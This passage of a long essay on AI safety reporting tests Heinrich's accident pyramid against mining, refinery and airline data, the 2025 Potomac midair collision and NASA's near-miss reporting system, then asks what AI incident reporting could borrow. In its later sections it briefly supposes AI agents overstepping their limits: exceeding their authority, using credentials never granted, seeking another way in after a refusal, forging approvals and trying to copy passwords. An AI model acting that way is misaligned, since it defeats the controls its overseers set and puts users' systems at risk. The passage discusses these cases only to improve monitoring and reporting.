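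Heinrich also defined "major injury" broadly, as any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner. A "minor injury" was a scratch, bruise or cut that needed first aid. Most of his major injuries were neither deaths nor fractures. Manuele describes a safety director who recorded one death and 30 lost-workday injuries in a year and thought this confirmed the pyramid, but Heinrich would have put all 31 in the top tier. The original ratio therefore can't be used to forecast deaths, let alone disasters that kill many people at once.

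Manuele makes a convincing case that Heinrich's figures have no known support. But the ratio could still be roughly right, and minor accidents could help predict severe ones even without a fixed ratio. Testing either possibility requires data on both kinds of accident from the same workplaces.

### When minor and severe accidents move apart

American workers' compensation claims suggest that severe injuries have fallen more slowly than minor ones. The number of claims relative to employment fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008. Manuele compared 1999 with 2003 and found that claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much.

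This is good evidence against an equal reduction but not against a smaller one, because the expensive claims did fall. The cost of a claim is also an imperfect measure of injury. If medical prices rose faster than other prices, the same broken leg could have moved into a higher bracket even with costs adjusted for inflation. Death counts are less affected by this problem. The United States recorded 4,679 workplace deaths in 2014, the most since 2011, although overall incident rates had dropped significantly.

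Fatal and non-fatal accident rates can even move in opposite directions. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, compared the two rates in Finland from 1977 to 1991, separately for construction and manufacturing. In construction, the fatality rate tended to be high when the non-fatal rate was low, a statistically significant relationship. Fatality rates also rose as the volume of building work declined. Saloniemi and Oksanen took these results as support for the view that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes.

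They also warned that statistics on non-fatal accidents partly reflect social practice. Deaths are hard to leave out of the records, but a minor injury such as a sprained wrist is counted only if someone reports it. If building workers reported fewer minor injuries when jobs were scarce, the non-fatal rate would fall for reasons unrelated to safety. The Finnish result is therefore strong evidence against using minor-accident rates to gauge the risk of severe accidents, and somewhat weaker evidence against the idea that minor and severe accidents have common causes.

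Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found a similar pattern among airlines, in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They took the major American carriers from January 1990 to March 1996 and calculated how many non-fatal events each had per 100,000 departures. They compared this with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed:

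death risk per flight = sum over all flights of the share of passengers killed ÷ number of flights

In the death-risk calculation, a crash that killed a fifth of the people on board added 0.2 to the sum, and a crash with no survivors added 1. Airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a slightly lower death risk for passengers. The correlation between the two was −0.10 for incidents alone, −0.21 for incidents and accidents together, −0.29 for accidents alone, and −0.34 for serious accidents. It should have been positive if minor events gave warning of fatal ones.

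The trend over time fit the pyramid just as poorly. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the reported rate of incidents and accidents at major domestic carriers doubled, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

These correlations are weak evidence that the true relationship is negative. Only a handful of airlines qualified as major, and with ten airlines a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Fatal crashes were also so rare that an airline's death risk depended largely on luck. USAir's was about five times that of its main competitors in 1987–1996, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. Barnett and Wang calculated that if the airlines had been equally safe, one of them would still have had a share of the losses as bad as USAir's about one time in nine.

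Almost any measure would correlate poorly with something that noisy. An airline that encourages its crews to report problems will also have a longer list of incidents, and may well be safer for it. Still, the airline figures show that nobody could have used the incident rate to tell which carrier was most dangerous. Barnett and Wang objected to using the rate as a measure of current safety, but they thought safety professionals should learn whatever they could from each non-fatal event.

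The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, shows the danger of using minor injury rates to judge the risk of a catastrophe. On 23 March, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tall distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a cloud, which ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180 others. An inquiry led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were running safely.

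Slips, cuts and falls depend largely on things like footwear, handrails and ladders. An explosion depends on pressure, liquid levels, alarms and valves, which safety engineers treat separately as process safety. A campaign to make workers hold the handrail can lower the injury rate without affecting any of these.

At Texas City, operators had repeatedly let the liquid run too high during earlier start-ups of the same tower, and flammable vapour had escaped from the same vent before. These events were warnings, but they had hurt few people and so barely affected the injury rate. The company did not investigate the abnormal start-ups as near misses.

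### Twenty-seven thousand mines

The best evidence for the pyramid comes from American mining. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012, including coal mines, stone quarries and sand and gravel pits. They used records that mines must by law send to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration to test whether a mine's accidents in one year helped predict a death there the next year. This design suits the question much better than comparing national totals, because the minor and severe accidents happened at the same place, with the minor ones first.

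Deaths were rare, with 668 cases in the whole period of a mine having at least one death in a year. These mines had more accidents of every type in the year before than other mines did. They averaged 5.48 injuries with lost or restricted workdays, compared with 0.53 at other mines, and 1.76 reportable events without injury, compared with 0.12.

Large mines have more hours worked and more accidents of every kind, so Yorio and Moore ran the analysis twice. They first tested each type of accident alone, then put all four types into one model with the number of hours that employees worked. The results are odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of a fatal year multiply for each additional accident in the year before. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

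| Accident in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, tested alone | Odds ratio, with hours and other types included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

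Tested alone, every type of accident predicted deaths, and the most severe type predicted them best. The middle two types were in the opposite order from what a pyramid implies, because injuries without lost workdays predicted deaths better than injuries with them. Once the model included hours worked and the other accident types, neither middle type had an effect. These two types made up 147,286 of the 171,039 non-fatal accidents in the table, or 86%. So for most accidents on file, knowing about one more added almost nothing to an estimate of the risk of death based on the mine's size and its other accidents.

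Hours worked, the mines' measure of exposure, mattered far more. The odds ratio for the natural logarithm of hours was 2.16, so doubling the hours raises the odds of a fatal year by about 70%. About 27 additional no-injury events would raise the odds as much.

The mine data also show no fixed ratio between tiers. Yorio and Moore estimate that about 83 no-injury events have the same effect as one disabling injury. They seem to have added up increases of 8% per event, but odds ratios multiply. It takes about 25 events, each with an odds ratio of 1.08, to match the 6.63 for one disabling injury. Including hours and the other types lowers the number to 16. Yorio and Moore themselves reject a fixed ratio, and say only that severe events should decline by an unknown amount after minor ones do.

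The researchers found a neater pyramid when they replaced the official injury categories with each mine's total of lost and restricted workdays. Compared with mines that lost no days, the odds of a death the following year were no higher at mines that lost 1 to 16 days, after allowing for hours worked. They were 1.75 times as high at mines that lost 17 to 100 days, and 2.69 times as high above 100 days. But the researchers chose these cut-offs after trying several and looking for clear differences in effect. The pattern needs a test on new data, because almost any large set of records can be grouped in some way that looks orderly.

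Yorio and Moore's evidence does not fully support their advice that mines can prevent deaths by reducing lesser accidents. A mine with weak management will probably have more twisted ankles and more deaths. Reducing the ankle injuries would prevent deaths only if the mine did it by improving its management, and not by, say, resurfacing the car park. Yorio and Moore did not examine whether the minor and fatal accidents had the same causes, and they leave that question to other researchers.

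### The same hazard, not the same ratio

Other researchers have looked at causes directly, with mixed results. In a test on British railways, Wright and van der Schaaf found consistent causes across low-severity and high-severity events. Yorio and Moore cite this test against the Finnish study, which suggested that the causes differ.

Whether minor and severe accidents appear to share causes depends largely on how finely an investigator divides the causes. Manuele quotes a study of 91,773 injury cases in Pennsylvania in 1953, in which unsafe acts contributed to 93% of the non-fatal injuries and 97% of the deaths, and hazardous physical conditions contributed to 92% and 94%, respectively. These similar percentages are weak evidence of common causes, because categories that cover almost every accident can't distinguish fatal accidents from minor ones. Someone who wants to know whether cut fingers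 warn of a refinery explosion has to compare more specific causes, such as those involving valves and blades.

Linda Bellamy's 2015 work on Dutch accidents helps explain why earlier findings conflict. She concluded that minor accidents can help prevent major ones, provided both come from the same type of hazard. On this view, you can learn something about falls from roofs by studying falls from low ladders, and about large gas leaks by studying small ones, but you can't learn much about gas leaks by studying falls, or the reverse. The ratio of minor to severe accidents also varies by hazard, as the confined-space count suggests.

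Suppose a company has 1,000 minor hand-tool injuries a year, with an average of one death for every 10,000 such injuries, and 50 minor injuries from falls at height, with one death for every 50. The expected number of deaths a year is 0.1 from hand tools and 1 from falls, or 1.1 in total. Halving the hand-tool injuries would cut total injuries by 48% but expected deaths by less than 5%. Halving the falls would cut expected deaths by 45% but total injuries by only 2%, a change that would be easy to miss on a chart.

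A manager whose bonus depends on the total injury rate has more reason to buy gloves than to remove a deadly hazard. Companies may therefore have cut the injuries that were most numerous and easiest to prevent, and left the hazards that kill. This could explain much of the evidence against the pyramid, even if minor and severe accidents sometimes share a cause.

### Counting only the events that could have killed

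Some safety specialists responded by applying the pyramid only to certain kinds of accidents. Manuele rejected Heinrich but allowed that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if a high energy source was present, as with electrical contacts or powered vehicles. In 2013 he went on to call for "major and somewhat drastic innovations" in how companies manage occupational risk, to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

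Companies that follow this approach look for precursors of serious injuries and fatalities, often called SIF precursors. These are minor events and near misses that could plausibly have killed or permanently disabled someone. A spanner that falls twenty metres and lands beside a worker qualifies. A worker twisting an ankle on a kerb and staying home for a week normally does not, even though the ankle would rank higher on an injury log. The companies decide which events to investigate mainly by the height, voltage, speed or pressure involved, and much less by the actual injury.

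The mining data fit this idea well. After the model adjusted for hours worked, no-injury events still predicted later deaths, but ordinary injuries did not. Yorio and Moore suggest, though they call it speculative, that the no-injury events had causes closer to those of fatal accidents. About 75% of these events (16,445) were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath.

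This follows from federal rules, which list the kinds of event that a mine must report even if nobody is hurt, including roof falls, gas ignitions, floods, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, and failures of hoisting equipment. The regulator had in effect already excluded the harmless no-injury events. Mine staff also don't have to guess how bad a particular roof fall might have been, because the type of event determines whether they must report it.

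How much such a filter removes depends on the industry and on which accidents count as potentially fatal. In the mines, the 16,445 rock falls made up just under 10% of the non-fatal accidents in the table. Some of the injuries must also have had the potential to kill, so the true share of potentially fatal accidents was higher. We can't apply this figure to an office or a hospital, and certainly not to a database of AI incidents.

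Without a list, this approach requires somebody to judge the potential severity of each event. If a company rewards low numbers, that person may judge fewer events to be potentially fatal. The mines' list avoids most of these problems, but only because a century of mining deaths had already shown what belongs on it.

### Which AI harms lead where

The mining and refinery evidence suggests checking whether each kind of routine AI harm shares a causal path with each kind of catastrophe, because the answer varies by pair.

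Voice-cloning scams involve some of the same steps as forging an order in a military crisis, but they have almost no bearing on loss of control, because in a scam the AI does what its user wants. Software that detects cloned voices could cut fraud substantially without making an agent any less inclined to use credentials it was never given.

Using a chatbot to build phishing sites could be an early step toward a large cyberattack on a hospital system or power grid. Both involve getting the model to help despite its safeguards, and phishing is a common way into a network. But attacking a grid also takes skills and access that building a phishing site does not, so only the early steps are the same.

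Invented citations in court filings point to a different kind of severe accident. In those cases someone acted on a false output without checking it. The same habit in a hospital could injure a patient, and if many hospitals relied on one model, a single fault could injure patients in all of them at about the same time.

Some minor incidents, such as the gym waiting-list case and the API-key case, resemble loss of control. The evidence from the mines suggests that they are more useful to someone worried about loss of control than a hundred large frauds, just as a rock fall in an empty tunnel is more useful to someone worried about deadly rock falls than a hundred cut fingers.

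A fixed ratio ignores these differences. The expected number of catastrophes of one kind is a sum over the types of report:

expected catastrophes = (reports of type 1 × chance that type 1 leads there) + (reports of type 2 × chance that type 2 leads there) + …

The AI Incident Database's editor listed 148 incidents for May to July 2026, of which 27 were scams and impersonation. If five of the others involved an agent exceeding its authority, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of growing into a loss-of-control catastrophe, and the remaining 143 incidents had no chance, the expected number of catastrophes would be 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. The five and the one in 1,000 are invented. Dividing 0.005 by all 148 incidents gives one catastrophe per 29,600 incidents, a ratio that someone might apply to the next three months.

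| Next three months | Scams | Agents exceeding authority | All reports | Forecast from the fixed ratio | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27 | 5 | 148 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Scams double | 54 | 5 | 175 | 0.0059 | 0.0050 |
| Agent cases double | 27 | 10 | 153 | 0.0052 | 0.0100 |

When scams double, the forecast rises by 18% although the danger has not changed, whereas a doubling of the agent cases doubles the danger but raises the forecast by 3%. The fixed ratio would be right only if the mix of reports never changed, but the mix has changed a great deal as deepfakes have spread.

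Nobody could estimate the ratio for AI incidents because there are no catastrophes to count, whereas Heinrich and Bird had serious injuries. If none of the database's roughly 1,800 entries led to a loss-of-control catastrophe, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the chance per entry at about 3 ÷ 1,800, or one in 600, and the lower limit is zero. For 148 new reports, that gives anything from no catastrophes to one every year or so. This range also assumes that a faked celebrity video is as likely to lead to a catastrophe as an escaping agent.

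The common-cause hypothesis may suit AI better than factories in one respect. Thousands of AI products can run on the same model, whereas a loose handrail in one factory has no connection with a loose handrail in another. If that model tends to look for another way in when it is refused access, the same tendency could cause a trivial nuisance in a booking app and a serious breach on a company's servers, depending on what the model could reach. Access seems to be the closest counterpart to height or voltage. A developer can often establish what an agent had access to from its permissions, without guessing what might have happened next.

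This works only if a report identifies the model, its permissions and what it did. Manuele read more than 1,700 workplace investigation reports and judged the information on causes inadequate in about 80%, even though most of the reports were written by people on the spot who could ask questions. A news story about a chatbot will rarely give better information on causes, and Cybernews found that most of the AI Incident Database's entries for 2025 don't identify the system involved.

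## How aviation collects and screens near-miss reports

American aviation has collected near-miss reports from the people involved for fifty years. A pilot who nearly hit a mountain can usually explain how it happened, whereas news stories about AI systems that misbehaved rarely give the cause. The collection began after a fatal crash. A few weeks before that crash, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of accident.

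On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for passing such information to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

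The United flight was both a near miss and a precursor, because its crew had gone through every step of the accident except the impact. United collected the report, understood it and warned the pilots it could reach, but escalation failed, and TWA's pilots never received the warning.

### From the cockpit to the database

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. It then handed the programme to the space agency NASA, which has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would have discouraged people from trusting the programme. A pilot who tells the FAA about flying at the wrong altitude is admitting it to the agency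 that can suspend the pilot's licence. NASA has no such power, although the FAA pays for the system.

Anyone involved in aviation may file a report. Of the 8,846 reports that reached NASA in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53%, private and other general-aviation pilots 16% and flight attendants 15%. Controllers and mechanics each sent about 3%. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a federal filing from 2025, estimates the yearly total at up to 126,000. About 85% of these arrive through airlines and other companies, which collect them in their own reporting programmes and forward them to NASA. Individuals send the other 18,900 or so directly.

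NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the limited immunity that people get in return for reporting. The FAA may still record a pilot's violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must have sent the report to NASA within ten days.

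NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Two of them read each report within five working days and decide how urgently to process it. If a report describes a hazard that needs immediate action, they send an alert. They also combine reports of the same event into one record, so that a pilot's and a controller's accounts of one near miss do not count twice.

The analysts then choose some reports for full analysis. They may call the reporter to clarify a point, and they label the event with a standard set of terms. They remove names and other identifying details, and return a strip from the top of the form to the reporter as proof of filing. After a final check, the record goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original. This protects the reporter, but nobody can later ask them what else happened.

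Only a small share of reports leads to an alert. By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it issued 36, about one for every 246 reports received that month. The rate was lower in 2023, when NASA received 106,087 reports. It expected to issue about 243 alerts that year, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023).

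Linda Connell, then the system's director, told the news organisation InvestigateWest that analysts fully processed only 20% of reports because the budget had not grown since 1997. That is the best figure for this share, but it is old. She gave the Flight Safety Foundation the same reason for publishing only the "top layer" of the reports. NASA now puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 for each report it expects. That pays for two experts to read a short account, but not to investigate it.

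Alerts usually concern a specific problem that someone can fix. In 2023, for example, reports showed that an FAA chart for pilots and the chart that controllers used gave different directions for the same holding pattern, in which aircraft circle while they wait. The FAA arranged a correction. At Los Angeles airport, a report about confusing markings led the airport to enlarge and move a painted X. NASA cannot order such changes.

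NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger reforms, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented, so the case for the system depends mostly on individual repairs like the corrected chart, and on the plausible belief that a few of them mattered a great deal.

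### Checking the reports against flight data

A rising number of voluntary reports is even harder to interpret than a rising number of AI incidents. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when far fewer people flew, and then recovered. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* relays NASA's view that the large number in 2023 was a good sign because it showed that people were willing to report. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, describes how controllers began to send far more reports after they got their own voluntary programme. That increase does not suggest that their work had become more dangerous.

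Aviation can check voluntary reports against automatically collected data. Aircraft carry recorders that store details of each flight, and many airlines routinely analyse the recordings to find risky manoeuvres. Radar and position signals from aircraft show how close two aircraft came. Airliners also have a collision-avoidance system, which first issues a traffic advisory telling the pilots to look for a nearby aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory telling them to climb or descend. Recorders can store both types of advisory.

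Independent data sometimes show high reporting rates. The full version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that people report 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A bird strike is easy to recognise, and the crew have little reason to be embarrassed by it. Near misses between aircraft are harder to capture, because someone has to notice the other aircraft, judge that it came too close and decide that the encounter is worth reporting.

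### The warnings before the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet, which PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines, was about to land on Runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River that crosses the approach to that runway.

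The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a year later. The report shows that only about 75 feet separated a helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum permitted altitude of 200 feet from a jet on the normal approach slope. The gap shrank if the helicopter strayed towards the runway. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

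The NTSB blamed the FAA for putting the route there, not reviewing it regularly and not acting on recommendations and available data. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter crew said they had the jet in sight, but they had not positively identified it. Their radio had not received part of the controller's instruction to pass behind it.

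Several organisations had evidence of the danger before the collision. The NTSB collected the figures in the table, which cover different periods because the FAA supplied the data that way.

| Source | Who could use it | Helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | Airlines, shared FAA–industry programme | 85 of 16,116 reports, February 2020 to October 2024 |
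| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA, shared programme | 26 of 520 reports, January 2011 to August 2023 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, shared programme | 90 of 172,518 reports, March 2013 to March 2024 |
| ASRS database | Anyone | 33 reports, 1988 to 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | None, October 2019 to February 2025 |
| Radar tracks, wide threshold | FAA, shared programme | 15,214 encounters, October 2021 to December 2024 |
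| Radar tracks, within 500 feet | FAA | 348 encounters, January 2018 to February 2025 |

The figure of 15,214 includes every time an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile (1.85 km) horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which happened about 390 times a month. The radar data do not record whether the pilots had agreed to keep apart by sight, so many of them may have seen each other and passed properly. Only 85 of the encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, or about one for every 11,000 airline take-offs and landings. By coincidence, pilots had also sent their airlines 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, but these covered a different set of events over a different period.

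The voluntary reports did not include most of the close encounters. Radar showed about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet (5.6 a month). Pilots and controllers together filed about 29 reports of close calls a year across all the systems in the table. Even if each report described a different one of the 67, more than half would have gone unreported.

Some of the reports that did exist were very specific. One pilot told ASRS about changing course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter, and blamed confusion about where aircraft should be during landings on Runway 33. Another pilot heading for Runway 33 saw a helicopter turn into the plane's path after the helicopter's crew had said they could see the plane. Controllers described the strain of handling helicopters and airliners at the same time, as the controller was doing on the night of the collision. In April 2024 an airline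 captain reported a helicopter about 300 feet below that nobody had warned the crew about, and suggested ways to time the traffic to keep this from happening again.

### Why nobody acted

Reagan National's rate of collision-avoidance alerts, the number the FAA could most easily compare between airports, was reassuring. Near the airport, pilots received automated instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of the 257 the FAA tracked. But combining all the alerts into one rate hid the ones that mattered, much as airline incident rates failed to track passengers' risk of death.

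The equipment also suppresses instructions to climb or descend below about 900 feet. The route crossed the Runway 33 approach far lower than that, so the equipment issued no such instructions where the hazard was worst. From 2021 to 2024, airliners near the airport recorded 5,328 of the milder traffic advisories because of helicopters, but only 78 instructions to climb or descend. About half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to save the milder advisories. The shared FAA–industry programme's analysis of airlines' confidential data had identified some risk near bridges farther away, but could not detect the same pattern close to the runway.

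Runway 33 also handled little traffic. About 7% of aircraft landing from the south used it, and the rest used Runway 1. An analyst calculating the risk per landing for the whole airport would have averaged the few dangerous landings with many more that never came near the helicopter route.

No organisation routinely counted the close encounters recorded on radar, even though the FAA had the tracks. In 2022 the FAA started a process for studying clusters of risky events, but it stopped after three months to revise the method and had not introduced the new version nationwide by the time of the NTSB's report. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones and that aviation had no standard definition of the term. More than a year after the collision, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy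 was still asking the FAA for a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA crash*.

The Army knew even less than the FAA. It did not analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety, its pilots had filed no near-miss reports about the area, and helicopter crews did not know when they had set off an alarm in an airliner. Yet nearly half of the helicopters that used the relevant stretch of Route 4 in the 13 months before the collision had flown above the altitude limit somewhere along it. The airline pilots' and controllers' unions told the NTSB that they had not seen a raised risk in the safety data. PSA did follow safety events at the airport, but it was worried about aircraft taking wrong turns on the ground.

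But people who worked there had noticed. CBS News' *Documents reveal 2 close calls between jets, military helicopters* reports that controllers had warned the FAA for more than a decade about mixing airliners and helicopters, and that two airliners' encounters with Army helicopters on the day before the collision each set off a cockpit alarm. Price found that an informal working group's proposals to make Route 4 safer had led to no changes, and that staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. "The data was there," Homendy said, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

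Helicopter encounters at this airport are easy to find in the reports now that the collision has happened. FAA software that sorted controllers' reports of these encounters identified Runway 33 as a theme, but only after someone had asked about helicopters near this airport. The 90 relevant reports were about one in every 1,900 mandatory reports. This is Wohlstetter's problem of signal and noise, and it would be unfair to expect an analyst to have spotted the danger just by reading through them all.

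In April 2025, less than three months after the collision, the FAA released a review of published helicopter routes at airports across the country, which used radar tracks, collision alarms and near-miss reports to identify hazards. The FAA had held this kind of data for years and could have done the same review earlier, particularly since its own rules required it to evaluate helicopter routes every year. At Reagan National, a scheduled check of a known hazard by someone with the authority to move a route would have helped more than collecting more data. The FAA has since removed Route 4 from its charts, but *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called in November 2026 for stronger safety oversight.

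### What AI developers have and what they lack

Near misses are useful in aviation because anyone can measure how close a miss was, investigators already know the types of accident, trained people can report what happened, and flights are counted. AI developers already have one of these four advantages and could build parts of the others.

A developer that charges for its models knows how many requests it served, and can use its logs to count the tasks its agents attempted and see which tools they used. PSA expressed its safety data as a rate per 10,000 flights, and a developer could publish the number of unauthorised actions per 10,000 agent tasks. Reagan National shows that the denominator has to match the hazard, though. If most tasks involve summarising documents, a rate for all tasks will be a poor measure of how often agents that hold passwords to live systems take unauthorised actions.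 Nobody has a complete count of use for models that people download and run on their own computers.

AI has no measure of how close an incident came to disaster that is comparable to the distance between two aircraft. A developer can log whether an agent tried to exceed its permissions and which control stopped it, much as radar records a close approach whether or not the pilots report it. Such logs would be valuable because an agent's user may never notice the attempt. But engineers who would read the same altitude from a radar track may disagree about how close a blocked attempt to copy a password came to causing serious harm. People in aviation have trouble agreeing on thresholds even with an exact measurement.

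Airlines had lost aircraft to mountains and midair collisions long before ASRS existed, so NASA's analysts know what kinds of accidents near misses can lead to. NASA (2021) describes ASRS as focusing on "precursors to the most severe events", which is easier when the severe events are familiar. The accident types for AI are only partly known. People know how AI-assisted fraud ends, but nobody has seen a complete catastrophe caused by losing control of an AI system. If developers drew up a list of reportable events like the one for mines, they would be guessing which early steps matter most.

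Trained reporters would be the hardest part of aviation's system to copy outside the AI companies. A pilot knows the assigned altitude and recognises a departure from it, but a person using a chatbot may not know what it had permission to do, or whether a strange answer was a lie, a software fault or a misunderstanding. Outside testers and engineers who run agents could judge this much better, and developers could train them to describe events in a common format. However, there are far fewer of them than pilots and flight attendants, and most work for the companies whose products they would be reporting on.

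The FAA's immunity would not transfer easily to AI either. It works because a pilot has a licence to lose and the FAA can promise not to take it. AI engineers have no comparable licence and are more likely to worry about losing their jobs, breaking a confidentiality agreement or handing evidence to someone who is suing their employer. An AI version of the immunity would have to protect them against those risks.

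Confidentiality would also remove more useful information from AI reports than from aviation reports. Analysts remove the airline's identity from aviation reports (NASA, 2021), but a report about a confusing chart remains useful without it. In an AI report, the model's name may be the most important fact, since other products may run on the same model. Removing the name might not hide the company anyway, because so few companies make the most capable models. It would be better to protect the person who reports and keep the model's name, at least for the analysts.

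### The argument for copying aviation

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified each system by its goal, who files and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the danger had developed, whether the law requires reports, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. They call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator. Several other writers have proposed a similar system for AI.

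Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems across the industries both help people learn from mistakes and hold them responsible, because people who expect punishment stop reporting. The usual solution is to have more than one system. Mandatory reports tend to cover deaths and other severe harm and go to regulators. Near-miss reports tend to be voluntary, although some proposals for AI would legally require them. Near misses also provide most of the material. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

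Another reason to keep even a well-meaning regulator away from the reports is that, as Wei and Heim note, regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad. The FAA had this incentive at Reagan National because it both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, and the dangerous route was its own. Price found that the FAA expects airlines to share hazard information with outsiders but does not ask the same of its own air traffic organisation.

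Wei and Heim argue that public AI databases cannot fill the gap alone, because industry and government don't participate enough and the databases often lack the details needed for learning. Eight of the nine industries have something beyond independent databases. A trusted recipient could collect what engineers know but newspapers never report. If aviation is a guide, cost is no great obstacle, since aviation spends $3 million a year to have experts read more than 100,000 reports, or about $24 each. Reading an AI report would probably cost more, because an agent's log can run to many pages.

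The strongest evidence against the idea comes from the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and asked NASA to run the copy, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. NASA expects about 4,000 rail reports a year, compared with 126,000 from aviation. It puts the processing cost at about $3 million a year for each system, which works out to about $750 per rail report.

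Anyone in aviation can report to NASA through ASRS, but the rail system protects workers only if their employer has an agreement with the regulator. A reporting system for AI incidents could avoid this limit by protecting individual reporters whether or not their company had joined. It would still get far more reports from willing companies, because most aviation reports now reach NASA through airlines.

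Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be willing to take part in voluntary reporting. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models and training data. Aviation's employee programmes often work through labour unions, which barely exist in AI. Harm from a general-purpose model can appear in a hospital, a bank or a school, so many more kinds of people would have to report, and no single regulator would cover them all. A friendly relationship between regulator and industry helps reporting in aviation, but in AI it could give a few powerful companies too much influence over their regulators.

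The competition objection seems weaker than the others. Airlines compete too, and in 1974 United's warning stayed inside the company. But by 2024 more than 250 organisations contributed to the shared FAA–industry programme, on condition of secrecy. Even the NTSB's requests need the programme board's approval. AI developers might accept similar terms, especially for faults that could embarrass all of them. However, secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to see what was happening near Reagan National.

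An AI version of ASRS would therefore be most useful for a failure like United's in 1974, when one company learned something that others urgently needed to know. If one developer found that its agents forged approvals in a particular kind of office software, a neutral recipient could warn the rest within days. The system would be much less useful when the organisation that has to make the change has already been warned. A developer could ignore an alert, just as the FAA went years without requiring the better collision-warning equipment that the NTSB recommended.

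## Scoring an event by how close it came to disaster

NASA's analysts rely on experience to decide which aviation reports deserve an alert. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further by calculating how likely a serious event reported by a nuclear plant was to end in core damage, meaning that the nuclear fuel overheats and starts to fail. NRC staff take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

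The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this scoring in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. An expert committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors as they appeared. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### From a plant's report to a probability

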